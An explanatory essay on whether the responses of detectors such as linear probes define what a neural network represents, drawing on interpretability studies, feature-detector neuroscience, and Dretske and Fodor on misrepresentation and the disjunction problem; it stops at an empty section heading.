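# Detector response as a criterion for what a neural network represents

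## What is a detector, and what does it mean for a network to represent something?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does some task well. People can learn almost nothing about how the network does the task by looking at these weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, therefore look for recognisable concepts in the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, such as whether a sentence is true, whether its subject is plural, or whether a picture shows a dog. They usually use a detector, a function that takes those internal numbers and returns a score for one concept. When the score is high for inputs with the concept and low for the rest, researchers often say that the network represents the concept.

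Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a detector's responses define what the network represents or are only evidence for it. Either way, a researcher's conclusion about what the network represents may depend on how they built the detector.

### From text to activations

Most of the recent work concerns language models. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model might assign the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to".

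The dominant design is the transformer. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps. An attention module computes, for each token, a weighted mix of information from the text so far and adds the result to that token's vector. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, computes another vector and adds it too. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps more or less like this:

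h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each module adds to a token's vector, so at any layer the vector equals its starting vector plus everything the modules have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation, written h, is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token for a given input, so it changes with the text while the network's weights stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 residual-stream activations, not counting the starting vectors.

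A list of 4,096 numbers also gives the position of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of the same length. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w, scaled by the length of w. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing the result by the length of w gives the projection. For example, in three dimensions with w = (1, 0, 2), the dot product is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 for the activation (2, −1, 3) and 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 for the activation (2, 4, −1).

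Directions matter because many concepts seem to line up with them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of a direction for furriness and one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and cautions that projections onto them should be read differently. A larger projection onto the first can mean more furriness, but a larger projection onto the second means that the input has more to do with the bridge, since nothing can be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge. The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that no single direction captures.

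### Building a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a labelled property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language processing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The simplest and most common kind is the linear probe, such as the one Aiersilan (2026) built for *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*.

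Aiersilan first took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers imitate mistakes people make, and joined each question once to a correct answer and once to an incorrect one. This gave 400 labelled texts, half labelled 1 for true and half labelled 0 for false. Llama-3.1-8B then processed each text once, without writing any of the answers itself, while Aiersilan recorded the activation at the last token of the answer in each layer.

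Next comes the training, on 280 of the 400 texts. For each activation the probe computes a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a direction and b a single number that shifts all the scores up or down. The training procedure adjusts w and b so that texts with the label 1 score high and texts with the label 0 score low. A further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the texts. Aiersilan set the threshold, the score above which a detector counts as responding, at 0.5.

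The researcher must then test the probe on new data, because a linear probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers in w can almost always separate 280 training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Aiersilan kept back 80 texts for this test. The probe at layer 13 classified 82.5% of them correctly, or about 66, averaged over three runs. Layer 13 was the best of all the layers tried, so this figure slightly overstates how well the method works. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it on new data in this way, and linearly decodable if the probe is linear.

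Another way to get w is to subtract the average activation of failed attempts at a problem from the average activation of successful ones. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this to study whether a model's activations show that its answer is right. However w is obtained, Belinkov points out, a probing result depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data.

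A single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP, can also serve as a detector, with its output value as the score. So can a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each feature corresponds to one direction, and its score is the amount of that direction in the sum.

### Hits, false alarms and AUC

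Every detector worth studying makes some mistakes, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds. Suppose a researcher tries a detector for texts about dogs on 100 texts, 20 of which are about dogs. To keep the counting simple, the detector gives only four different scores, and its threshold is 0.5.

| Score | Texts about dogs | Other texts | Does the detector respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
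| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 3 | 16 | No |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56 | No |
| All scores | 20 | 80 | On 24 of 100 |

The hit rate is the share of cases with the concept on which the detector responds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the concept on which it responds, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the concept, is 20%. Precision is the share of responses that are hits, 16 of 24, or about 67%. Accuracy is 88%, only 8 points above what a detector that never responded would score.

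Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If we run the same detector on 10,000 texts of which only 100 are about dogs, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, it produces 80 hits and 990 false alarms. Its precision falls to about 7%, although neither the detector nor the network has changed.

All these figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8 the hit rate in the table drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. Researchers who want a measure without a threshold use the AUC (the "area under the curve", also written AUROC). Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, write it as a probability:

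AUC = Pr[ s(h⁺) > s(h⁻) ]

Here h⁺ is the activation for a randomly drawn case with the concept, and h⁻ is the activation for a randomly drawn case without it. The 20 dog texts and 80 other texts form 1,600 pairs. Counting each tie as half, the dog text has the higher activation in 1,468 of them, so the AUC is about 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector ranks cases no better than chance, and 1.0 means every positive case scores above every negative one. Aiersilan's probe for true answers reached 0.914.

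Goel and colleagues measured how a probe's AUC changes through the layers. They gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong result planted in an earlier step, and trained probes to detect which problems contained a planted error. On the starting vector of the last token, the AUC was exactly 0.5 because that vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. After one layer, the AUC had risen by about 0.4. At the best layer, it was above 0.98 for all five models.

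Two detectors with the same AUC could fail on completely different kinds of cases. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports AUC as its main measure for probes that pick out posts about self-harm, but it also lists the errors. Most of the false alarms were posts campaigning for mental health, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis. The misses were mostly posts that used figurative language, referred to pop culture, or had a legal or news setting. This pattern raises the possibility that the probe was responding to something close to self-harm, such as the vocabulary people use when they discuss it openly.

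### Thin and thick senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" commonly means whatever a network computes between its input and its output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least restrictive of three usages. Any function of some data counts as a representation of that data, unless it gives the same value for every input. By this standard, every activation in a language model represents the text, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This definition works for engineers, who can compare representations by how compact they are or how much they help with a task, without first settling what the word means.

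Philosophers usually require more than a detector's response before they call a state a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, say that tracking something in the world is usually not enough, and that what the state does inside the system also matters. Millière and Buckner find that theories of representation have largely converged on requiring that the state carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information in a way suited to the thing.

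The thick sense also requires that a representation can be wrong. A map that puts a river in the wrong place is still a map of that river, whereas a heart rate can't be wrong about anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first this person reaches to the left for things that are on the right, and a natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are. But the flip loses no information, so this person's visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, and measuring information alone would not reveal the mistake.

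The same contrast applies to a language model. After the text "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". In the thin sense, every activation involved represents this text. In the thick sense, a particular state would represent the subject as plural, and later layers would rely on that state to choose the verb. The state could also occur by mistake when the subject is singular, which would explain why the model chose the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner add that explaining what makes this a mistake requires an account of what the state is supposed to indicate. Theories in this tradition usually base that account on a history of selection, by evolution or by training.

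The two senses are easily confused. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that engineers call intermediate activations "representations" because they assume that the activations do a representational job. If so, engineers who use the word loosely are also making a claim in the thick sense, without having to argue for it.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

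A representation in the thick sense has a vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is the river. In a language model, the vehicle might be a large projection onto some direction at layer 13, and the content might be that the subject is plural. Vehicles can be fairly abstract. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, notes that vehicles in a neural network are generally not single neurons or even sets of neurons.

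Interpretability researchers often use "feature" both for a part of the network and for the property of the input that it detects. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that explains the distinction to them, Williams collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which places features inside the network. In the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dogs. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes slipped into using it for a part of the model.

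Even people who use "feature" to mean something inside the network use it for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's learned set, and a component of a circuit (a group of parts that together produce some behaviour).

The ambiguity is harmful because the same sentence can be read as two different claims. "We found a dog feature" may mean that a researcher found a direction whose score tends to be high on texts about dogs, or that something in the network stands for dogs. The first claim is about a vehicle, or a candidate for one, and a table of hits and false alarms can support it directly. The second claim assigns a content, which requires an argument in addition to the table.

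A probe is a detector that a researcher trains after the network is finished. The network never computes the probe's score, so the probe is neither the vehicle of a representation nor its content. But a neuron's output is part of the network's own computation, so when the detector is a neuron, it is also the candidate vehicle.

### The detector-response criterion

The shortest way from the table to a content is to let the responses decide. Write x for an input, h(x) for its activation at the chosen layer and token, s for the detector's score and τ for the threshold. The detector-response criterion then identifies the represented concept C with a set:

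C = { x : s(h(x)) > τ }

The concept is the set of inputs on which the score exceeds the threshold. This defines the concept by its extension, the things it applies to. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates this kind of definition with the concept of a metro, which one could define by pointing to every metro system on earth. One could instead state the properties that something needs to count as a metro.

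Few researchers would accept the formula as stated, but common ways of talking come close to it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* goes directly from a large projection onto the furriness direction to the statement that the model represents the input as strongly involving furriness. Goel and colleagues call linear decodability the standard way to operationalise the claim that a model has encoded a feature. Explicit definitions tend to require more. Freiesleben requires that a part of the model be active on instances of the concept and that removing or altering that part change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues likewise define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. A detector's responses are relevant only to the first condition in each definition.

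When applied to the 100 invented texts, the formula yields a set of 24: the 16 dog texts that the detector caught and the 8 other texts that set it off. Suppose those 8 are all about wolves. They are false alarms if the standard is "about a dog". But if the set itself is the concept, the wolf texts belong to it, the 4 dog texts that the detector missed do not, and the detector has made no errors. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate had a meaning only because the labels came from somewhere other than the detector. Anyone who takes the formula as a definition must therefore find a second standard by which the network can be wrong, or give up the idea that it can misrepresent a wolf as a dog. This problem does not arise if the formula is a rule of evidence. The 24 responses then suggest a hypothesis about what the network represents, and the responses to wolf texts count against the hypothesis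 that it represents dogs.

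## Why define a represented concept by what a detector responds to?

In the 1950s, long before anyone trained a probe on a language model, neuroscientists began naming nerve cells after the things that set them off. In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of representation on a similar idea. Much of the criterion's appeal and a detailed argument against it come from this earlier work.

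### Naming a nerve fibre by what excites it

Early researchers recorded from a frog's optic nerve while shining small spots of light into the eye, and sorted the nerve's fibres by whether each one fired when the light came on, when it went off, or both times. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that spots of light were the wrong thing to show a frog, because it will starve among motionless food but leap at any small object that moves like an insect. They therefore put an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye, used magnets to move objects across the hemisphere's inner surface, and recorded from single fibres.

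They found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to sharp edges, to small dark objects with curved outlines, to moving edges and to dimming. The fibres for small dark objects did not respond when the lights went on or off, when a long straight edge crossed the part of the scene they covered, or when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. The fibres responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but the response disappeared when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

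They generally named a fibre after the quality that excited it most. To find this quality, they looked for the stimulus that produced the largest response, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference. This is stricter than collecting the inputs that a detector responds to, because the researcher must also vary them one aspect at a time.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, took the same approach further into the brain. They classified 233 of the 303 cells they recorded as "simple" and the other 70 as "complex". For many simple cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light at one particular angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. One complex cell responded to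 a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its part of the scene, but not to round spots of any size. A label such as "horizontal line" summarises this cell's behaviour well and can be used to predict its response to untested slits.

According to Martin's *A Brief-History of the Feature Detector* (1994), the hypothesis had become the recurring theme of most work on sensory systems by the 1990s. But an early example suggested that responses alone might not settle what a cell represents. Horace Barlow reported in 1953 that some cells in the frog's retina were especially sensitive to small moving objects, and he noted that they could serve the frog as "fly detectors". Researchers later found cells with these properties in many other vertebrates, including primates, as Mollon recounts in *Neural Analysis* (1977). If responses alone determined what a cell represents, such a cell in a monkey would have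 to be a fly detector too. Anyone who calls only the frog's cells fly detectors is also relying on what frogs eat and what they do when those cells fire.

### Dretske's indicator theory

Dretske's theory offers a way to connect responses with content. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identifies the content of a signal with the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in a lawful way. The definition in his 1981 book uses a conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

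Pr( s is F | r ) = 1

given fixed background conditions. In an example quoted in a review of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is still some fuel left only if, given its reading, it is certain that there is some.

Few detectors meet this standard. For the dog detector, the corresponding probability is its precision, which was only 67% on the 100 invented texts. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects that Dretske is wrong to require a probability of 1, though he doesn't consider the mistake fatal to Dretske's general plan. Relaxing the requirement has a cost, however. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then

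precision = Hb / (Hb + F(1 − b))

Precision stays at 1 as the concept becomes rarer only if F is zero. A researcher who accepts a probability of, say, 0.6 as sufficient would have to conclude that the dog detector's response carries information about dogs in the original sample but not in the larger one, where dog texts are rarer.

The strict definition also rules out error, because a signal carries the information that s is F only if s is F. Dretske's later theory allows for error by adding a function. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar when it hears a tone, because pressing it brings food. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain already indicates the tone. During training, C comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the tone. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of the account, C then has the function of indicating the tone, and an indicator with this function is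 a representation. If C later occurs without a tone, it still has that function, so it misrepresents.

A detector's responses can show that a state indicates something, which is the first half of this theory, but not that the state came to affect behaviour because it indicates that thing. A neuron or direction in a trained network might have acquired such a function during training, but a probe's score can't have, because the score is not part of the network.

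Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, although he thinks some aspects of the failure point towards a better theory. A related difficulty is that many things can cause the same state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a state that should mean "dog" but that a blow to the head could also produce. A theory of content has to explain why the state does not mean "dog or blow to the head". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

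### The same method in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers use computerised versions of what Lettvin and colleagues did with magnets. Räz (2023) reviews several in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. One, Network Dissection, finds the regions of pictures that most strongly activate a neuron in an image classifier, and compares them with regions that a separate program has labelled. A network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars had a neuron that matched the label "airplane", although nobody had trained it to find aeroplanes. Another method, feature visualisation, constructs a picture that maximises a neuron's output. Räz takes such methods as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, but argues that a set of examples does not fully determine a concept's meaning.

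Researchers studying language models more often use linear probes, and they often infer what a model encodes directly from successful decoding. Goel and colleagues, who treat linear decodability as the standard test, found that their probes succeeded on planted errors and concluded that the model "has linearly encoded the relevant fact about its context". They chose linear probes because a more flexible classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no interpretable direction in the activations.

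### Constitutive, evidential and practical readings

A researcher who says that a network represents a concept because a detector responds to it could mean any of three things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

On the constitutive reading, a detector's responses determine which concept the network represents. This makes claims about representation very easy to test, since a single response to a text about wolves refutes the claim that the concept is "dog". The drawback, as with the invented wolf texts, is that the network can't make mistakes. Arguments about misrepresentation and the disjunction problem are therefore aimed mainly at this reading. The threshold also matters more on this reading. In the invented example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the set of responses from 24 texts to 14, which changes the represented concept.

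On the evidential reading, the detector's responses support the claim about content to some degree, but something else makes it true, such as how the network uses the state. The threshold is then like the cut-off in a blood test, where moving the cut-off changes who tests positive but not who is ill. The main threat to this reading is other explanations of the responses, such as the detector picking up a cue that usually accompanies the concept.

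On the practical reading, the detector's responses only have to be useful. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) discusses an example from neuroscience, brain–machine interfaces, which decode a person's brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Their designers are little concerned with whether the decoding resembles anything the brain does, and they draw no conclusions about what the brain represents.

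Disappointing results count against the practical reading, though philosophical arguments about content do not. Goel and colleagues used their probes to trigger an intervention when a model appeared to be working from a wrong intermediate result. Telling the model to recheck its work spoiled correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four wrong solutions and spoiled none, which is a small gain given that the probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly.

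One attraction of the criterion, on all three readings, is that it requires no report from the system under study. Hubel and Wiesel's cats were anaesthetised, and could not have described what they saw even if awake. A language model can describe its own state, but the description may be worthless. When Goel and colleagues made models state their confidence in a fixed format, the answers clustered at two extreme values, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. Uncertainty measures calculated from the models' output probabilities also detected the planted errors poorly, with an AUC on average 0.41 below the probe's.

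A detector can therefore disagree with a model's output, which makes it interesting to anyone who worries that a model's answers might hide a problem. The meaning of the disagreement depends on the reading. Goel and colleagues describe their result as "knowing but not saying". On the constitutive reading, this follows, at least if "knowing" means no more than representing. On the evidential reading, the probe might instead be responding to some trace of the wrong number that the model never treats as an error. Because digits, units and magnitudes differed between their correct and corrupted texts, Goel and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by training probes on four types of error and testing them on a fifth. The probes still detected the errors. This makes it less likely that they depended on the surface form of one type of error, but it does not show that the models used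 the information.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a similar debate about brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. To decode a scan, researchers train a linear classifier, much like a linear probe, to tell apart the patterns of activity that two kinds of picture produce. Many then treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the activity represents whatever the classifier distinguishes, an inference Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum. Because the dictum is about evidence, their argument against it threatens the evidential reading as well as the constitutive one.

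They reconstruct the reasoning behind it more or less as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it, since the brain itself has to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that suits its function, which is close to Dretske's view.
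4. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, much as a single neuron might do with its inputs, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the brain's own decoding.
5. So what a linear classifier can decode is probably what the activity represents.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers, because a sufficiently powerful one could extract information that the brain cannot use. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have the same fault. They call these classifiers "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

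Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, which is known to represent the orientation of lines. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, so the dictum gives the right answer here. But a typical voxel is more than 2 mm across, too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for orientation. Researchers have proposed that the classifiers exploit uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. So even when the dictum gives the right answer, decoding may work for reasons that have little to do with how the brain represents orientation.

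The dictum sometimes gives the wrong answer. Most cells in V5, an area specialised for motion, respond to a particular direction of movement, whereas fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5, so trusting only the most accurate classifiers would not solve the problem. Nor does low accuracy reliably show that information is absent. In macaques, classifiers failed to decode the identity of faces from fMRI scans of a region where recordings from single neurons show that the brain represents it strongly.

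Checking the decoded information against behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think a correlation is enough. They describe a study in which people had to distinguish shapes. Two visual areas contained information about the shape's category, but only one area's information was stronger when people answered correctly. This is some evidence that people relied on that area. But the information in an area would also predict behaviour if it merely correlated with the information the brain uses.

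Not all of this applies to language models. Researchers can read every number in an activation exactly, so nothing corresponds to the coarseness of voxels. Step 4 is also easier to defend for a transformer than for a brain, because attention modules and MLPs both begin by computing weighted sums of the activations they receive, so the next module could in principle decode any property that a linear probe can. But probes are still greedy, in that training selects whichever direction best separates the labelled texts, even if no later module computes anything from it. For language models, then, linear decoding supports the claim that information is present in a usable format, which is a stronger claim than Ritchie and colleagues accept for fMRI but a weaker one than the dictum.

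### Replacing the classifier with a model of behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues want to improve decoding by relying on behaviour instead of assuming that the classifier works like the brain. Behaviour certainly depends on how the brain decodes its own signals. Psychologists have long modelled stimuli as points in a space, where distances predict which stimuli people find similar, how they categorise them and how fast they respond. If patterns of brain activity have the same structure, and a psychological model applied to those patterns predicts what people do, we have a better reason to think that the activity represents the stimuli.

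In one example, researchers compared people's similarity ratings for pictures of animals and objects with patterns of brain activity. The activity that best matched the ratings varied along a scale from less to more animate, rather than falling into two separate groups. A classifier trained to separate animate from inanimate things might have worked well without revealing this scale. In another example, researchers measured how far each pattern of activity lay from a classifier's decision boundary. People responded faster to stimuli whose patterns lay farther from the boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

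Ritchie and colleagues present these studies as a way forward and do not claim that the studies establish what the brain represents. Their caution seems right, because activity in one area could share the structure of a representation elsewhere without itself contributing to behaviour. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changed.

A simple counterpart for language models is to test whether a probe's score predicts what the model does. Goel and colleagues did this on the problems with planted errors, comparing scores when the error led to a wrong final answer with scores when the model recovered. The probes had detected the errors well, but they predicted these failures little better than chance in all five models. This counts against the idea that a stronger error signal leads to a worse answer. It is weaker evidence against the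 claim that the models represent the errors, because a model might represent an error equally strongly whether or not it goes on to correct it.

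## Which concept does a set of responses pick out?

The invented dog detector responded to 24 texts, all of them about dogs or wolves, so "dog or wolf" fits its responses better than "dog" does. In the example philosophers usually use to illustrate this difficulty, horses normally cause a certain state in a person's mind, and one evening a cow in poor light causes it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow at dusk", so it is accurate when the cow causes it, and the person has made no mistake.

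### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, who gave the disjunction problem its best-known form, was not trying to refute causal theories of content. He thought that something like them offered the best hope of explaining how mental states can be about things. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, considers a state R that situations of one type, S, usually cause. His argument goes roughly like this:

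1. On a causal theory, R represents the situations with which it correlates.
2. Situations of another type, T, sometimes cause R too. We would like to count these occurrences of R as errors.
3. R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone, because some occurrences of R come without an S, but none come without either an S or a T.
4. So R represents "S or T", and it is true when a T causes it.

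The last step assumes that a state represents whatever it correlates with best, an assumption Fodor compares to a principle of charity. This rule is very charitable to the dog detector, because counting the 8 wolf texts as correct raises the detector's precision from 67% to 100%.

Dretske's first defence, in his 1981 book, was that learning fixes the content of R. A teacher makes sure that only Ss cause R while the pupil is learning, and if a T causes R afterwards, that is an error. Fodor calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". He objects that no clear moment separates learning from use. His main objection, though, is that a T would presumably have caused R during training if one had turned up, because a T is enough to cause R afterwards. The pupil was therefore learning to respond to "S or T" all along, and the lessons happened to contain no Ts. Dretske could reply that the teacher would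 have corrected the pupil. Fodor rejects this too, because the content of R would then depend on the teacher's intentions, and a theory of content is supposed to explain intentions.

This exchange applies almost literally to a trained probe. The labels act as the teacher, and training ends at a definite moment, so Fodor's complaint about the end of learning doesn't apply. His main objection still does, because if the training texts included no wolves, a wolf text would have set off the probe just before training ended, as it does now. The researcher can insist that they would have labelled the wolf text 0, but that only shows what the researcher meant by "dog", not what the network represents.

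Another defence counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, which would exclude cows at dusk. Fodor thinks this works only for things with a purpose. A faulty thermometer misrepresents the temperature because people make thermometers to measure it. The diameter of a coin in somebody's pocket also varies with air temperature and body temperature, but nothing makes one of these what the diameter represents and the other a background condition. Fodor would accept natural purposes as well as human ones. But he notes that, even then, a mechanism that works properly will always produce true states, so every error has to come from a malfunction.

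### Applying the replies to a trained network

Fodor's later solution, asymmetric dependence, starts from the idea that cows at dusk cause the horse state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, so would cows that look like horses, whereas better lighting would stop the cows without affecting the horses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state means "horse" if:

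1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of how the state first arose.

To test the second condition in a network, a researcher could edit the weights until dog texts no longer produced a given state, check whether wolf texts still did, and then try the reverse. But the standard objections to the theory apply to networks at least as strongly as to brains. A microelectrode can make neurons fire whether or not dogs can, which violates the second condition. Researchers do the equivalent whenever they steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations to see how its output changes.

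Even if we ignore such interventions, a dog can affect a language model only through text. If English speakers renamed dogs, new texts about dogs would stop producing the state, but the old word would still produce it. The state's link with dogs therefore depends on its link with the word, so by the second condition the state means the word "dog" and not the animal. If a network processes dogs and wolves with exactly the same weights, no edit can break the state's link with dogs without also breaking its link with wolves, so the state means neither.

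Ruth Millikan and other philosophers appeal instead to what natural selection favoured. In the encyclopedia's example, some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, and these rabbits survive more often. Things that look like dogs set off the neurons too, but only real dogs prey on rabbits, so real dogs explain why the neurons spread. On this view, a response to a look-alike is an error. But "predator with certain characteristics" explains the rabbits' survival at least as well as "dog" does.

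This reply carries over to networks more easily than asymmetric dependence does, because training is also a kind of selection, which keeps weight changes that reduce the network's errors on its task. But a language model's initial training rewards only predicting the next token, and a state that tracks what people commonly write would be at least as useful for this as one that tracks what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that further training on human feedback can give a model's states the causal history that meaning requires. If the people giving feedback prefer true answers, that history favours "true" over "commonly written". But it fits "what a rater would accept" equally well, so the problem with the rabbits arises here too.

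On Nicholas Shea's view, as Yetman (2025) summarises it in *Representation in large language models*, correct representation explains why a system succeeds and incorrect representation explains why it fails. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a similar requirement to language models. He discusses an experiment that compared three models' activations for colour words with coordinates describing how the colours look, and found a modest but statistically significant match. According to Williams, such a match can give the activations content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains how the model succeeds at a task. Otherwise the match might be an artefact of another one, such as a match between the activations and the way people use colour words, which in turn reflects how the colours look.

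Yetman thinks requiring success is too strong, because a driver who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. For the same reason, he leaves out the requirement that a representation be capable of error, which Harding defends.

### A probe for "true" or "commonly said"

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements labelled true or false. All the true ones happen to be things that people commonly say, and none of the false ones are. The researcher has then used only two of the four possible kinds of statement:

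| | Commonly said | Rarely said |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Goldfish live in water" (training item, label 1) | "Goldfish can remember things for months" (test item) |
| False | "Goldfish forget everything within seconds" (test item) | "Goldfish have feathers" (training item, label 0) |

Let T(x) = 1 if statement x is true and C(x) = 1 if people commonly say it, with each equal to 0 otherwise. In the training set, T(x) = C(x) for every item. Renaming the label from "true" to "commonly said" would therefore leave its values unchanged, and the same training procedure would produce the same probe. Testing the probe on held-out statements from the same collection doesn't help, because T and C agree on those as well. Its accuracy is the same for both concepts.

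The two kinds of test item separate the readings. A probe for truth should respond to the statement about remembering for months and not to the one about forgetting within seconds, and a probe for common sayings should do the opposite. But a probe may also do something in between. Suppose that one direction in the activations carries T and another carries C. Leaving out the constant b, the probe's score is

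s(x) = aT(x) + cC(x)

On the training items, this equals either a + c or 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give the same training scores, although they can give very different scores to the test items:

| Weights | True, commonly said | True, rarely said | False, commonly said | False, rarely said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0, c = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
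| a = 0.5, c = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Training procedures often penalise large weights. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the usual penalty is proportional to a² + c². For a fixed sum, this is smallest when a and c are equal, which favours the probe in the bottom row. With a threshold of 0.4, that probe responds to anything that is true or commonly said, and with a threshold of 0.6 it responds only to things that are both. So Fodor's disjunction can be the ordinary result of training a probe on items that never separate two properties.

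A well-chosen dataset can help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for common sayings. Many of the false texts that Aiersilan took from TruthfulQA belong in the "false, commonly said" cell, and a probe for common sayings would do badly on them. But the table compares only these two readings. A probe that responds to sentences that sound like an encyclopedia might also pass the test for truth in all four cells.

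### Truth probes and the word "not"

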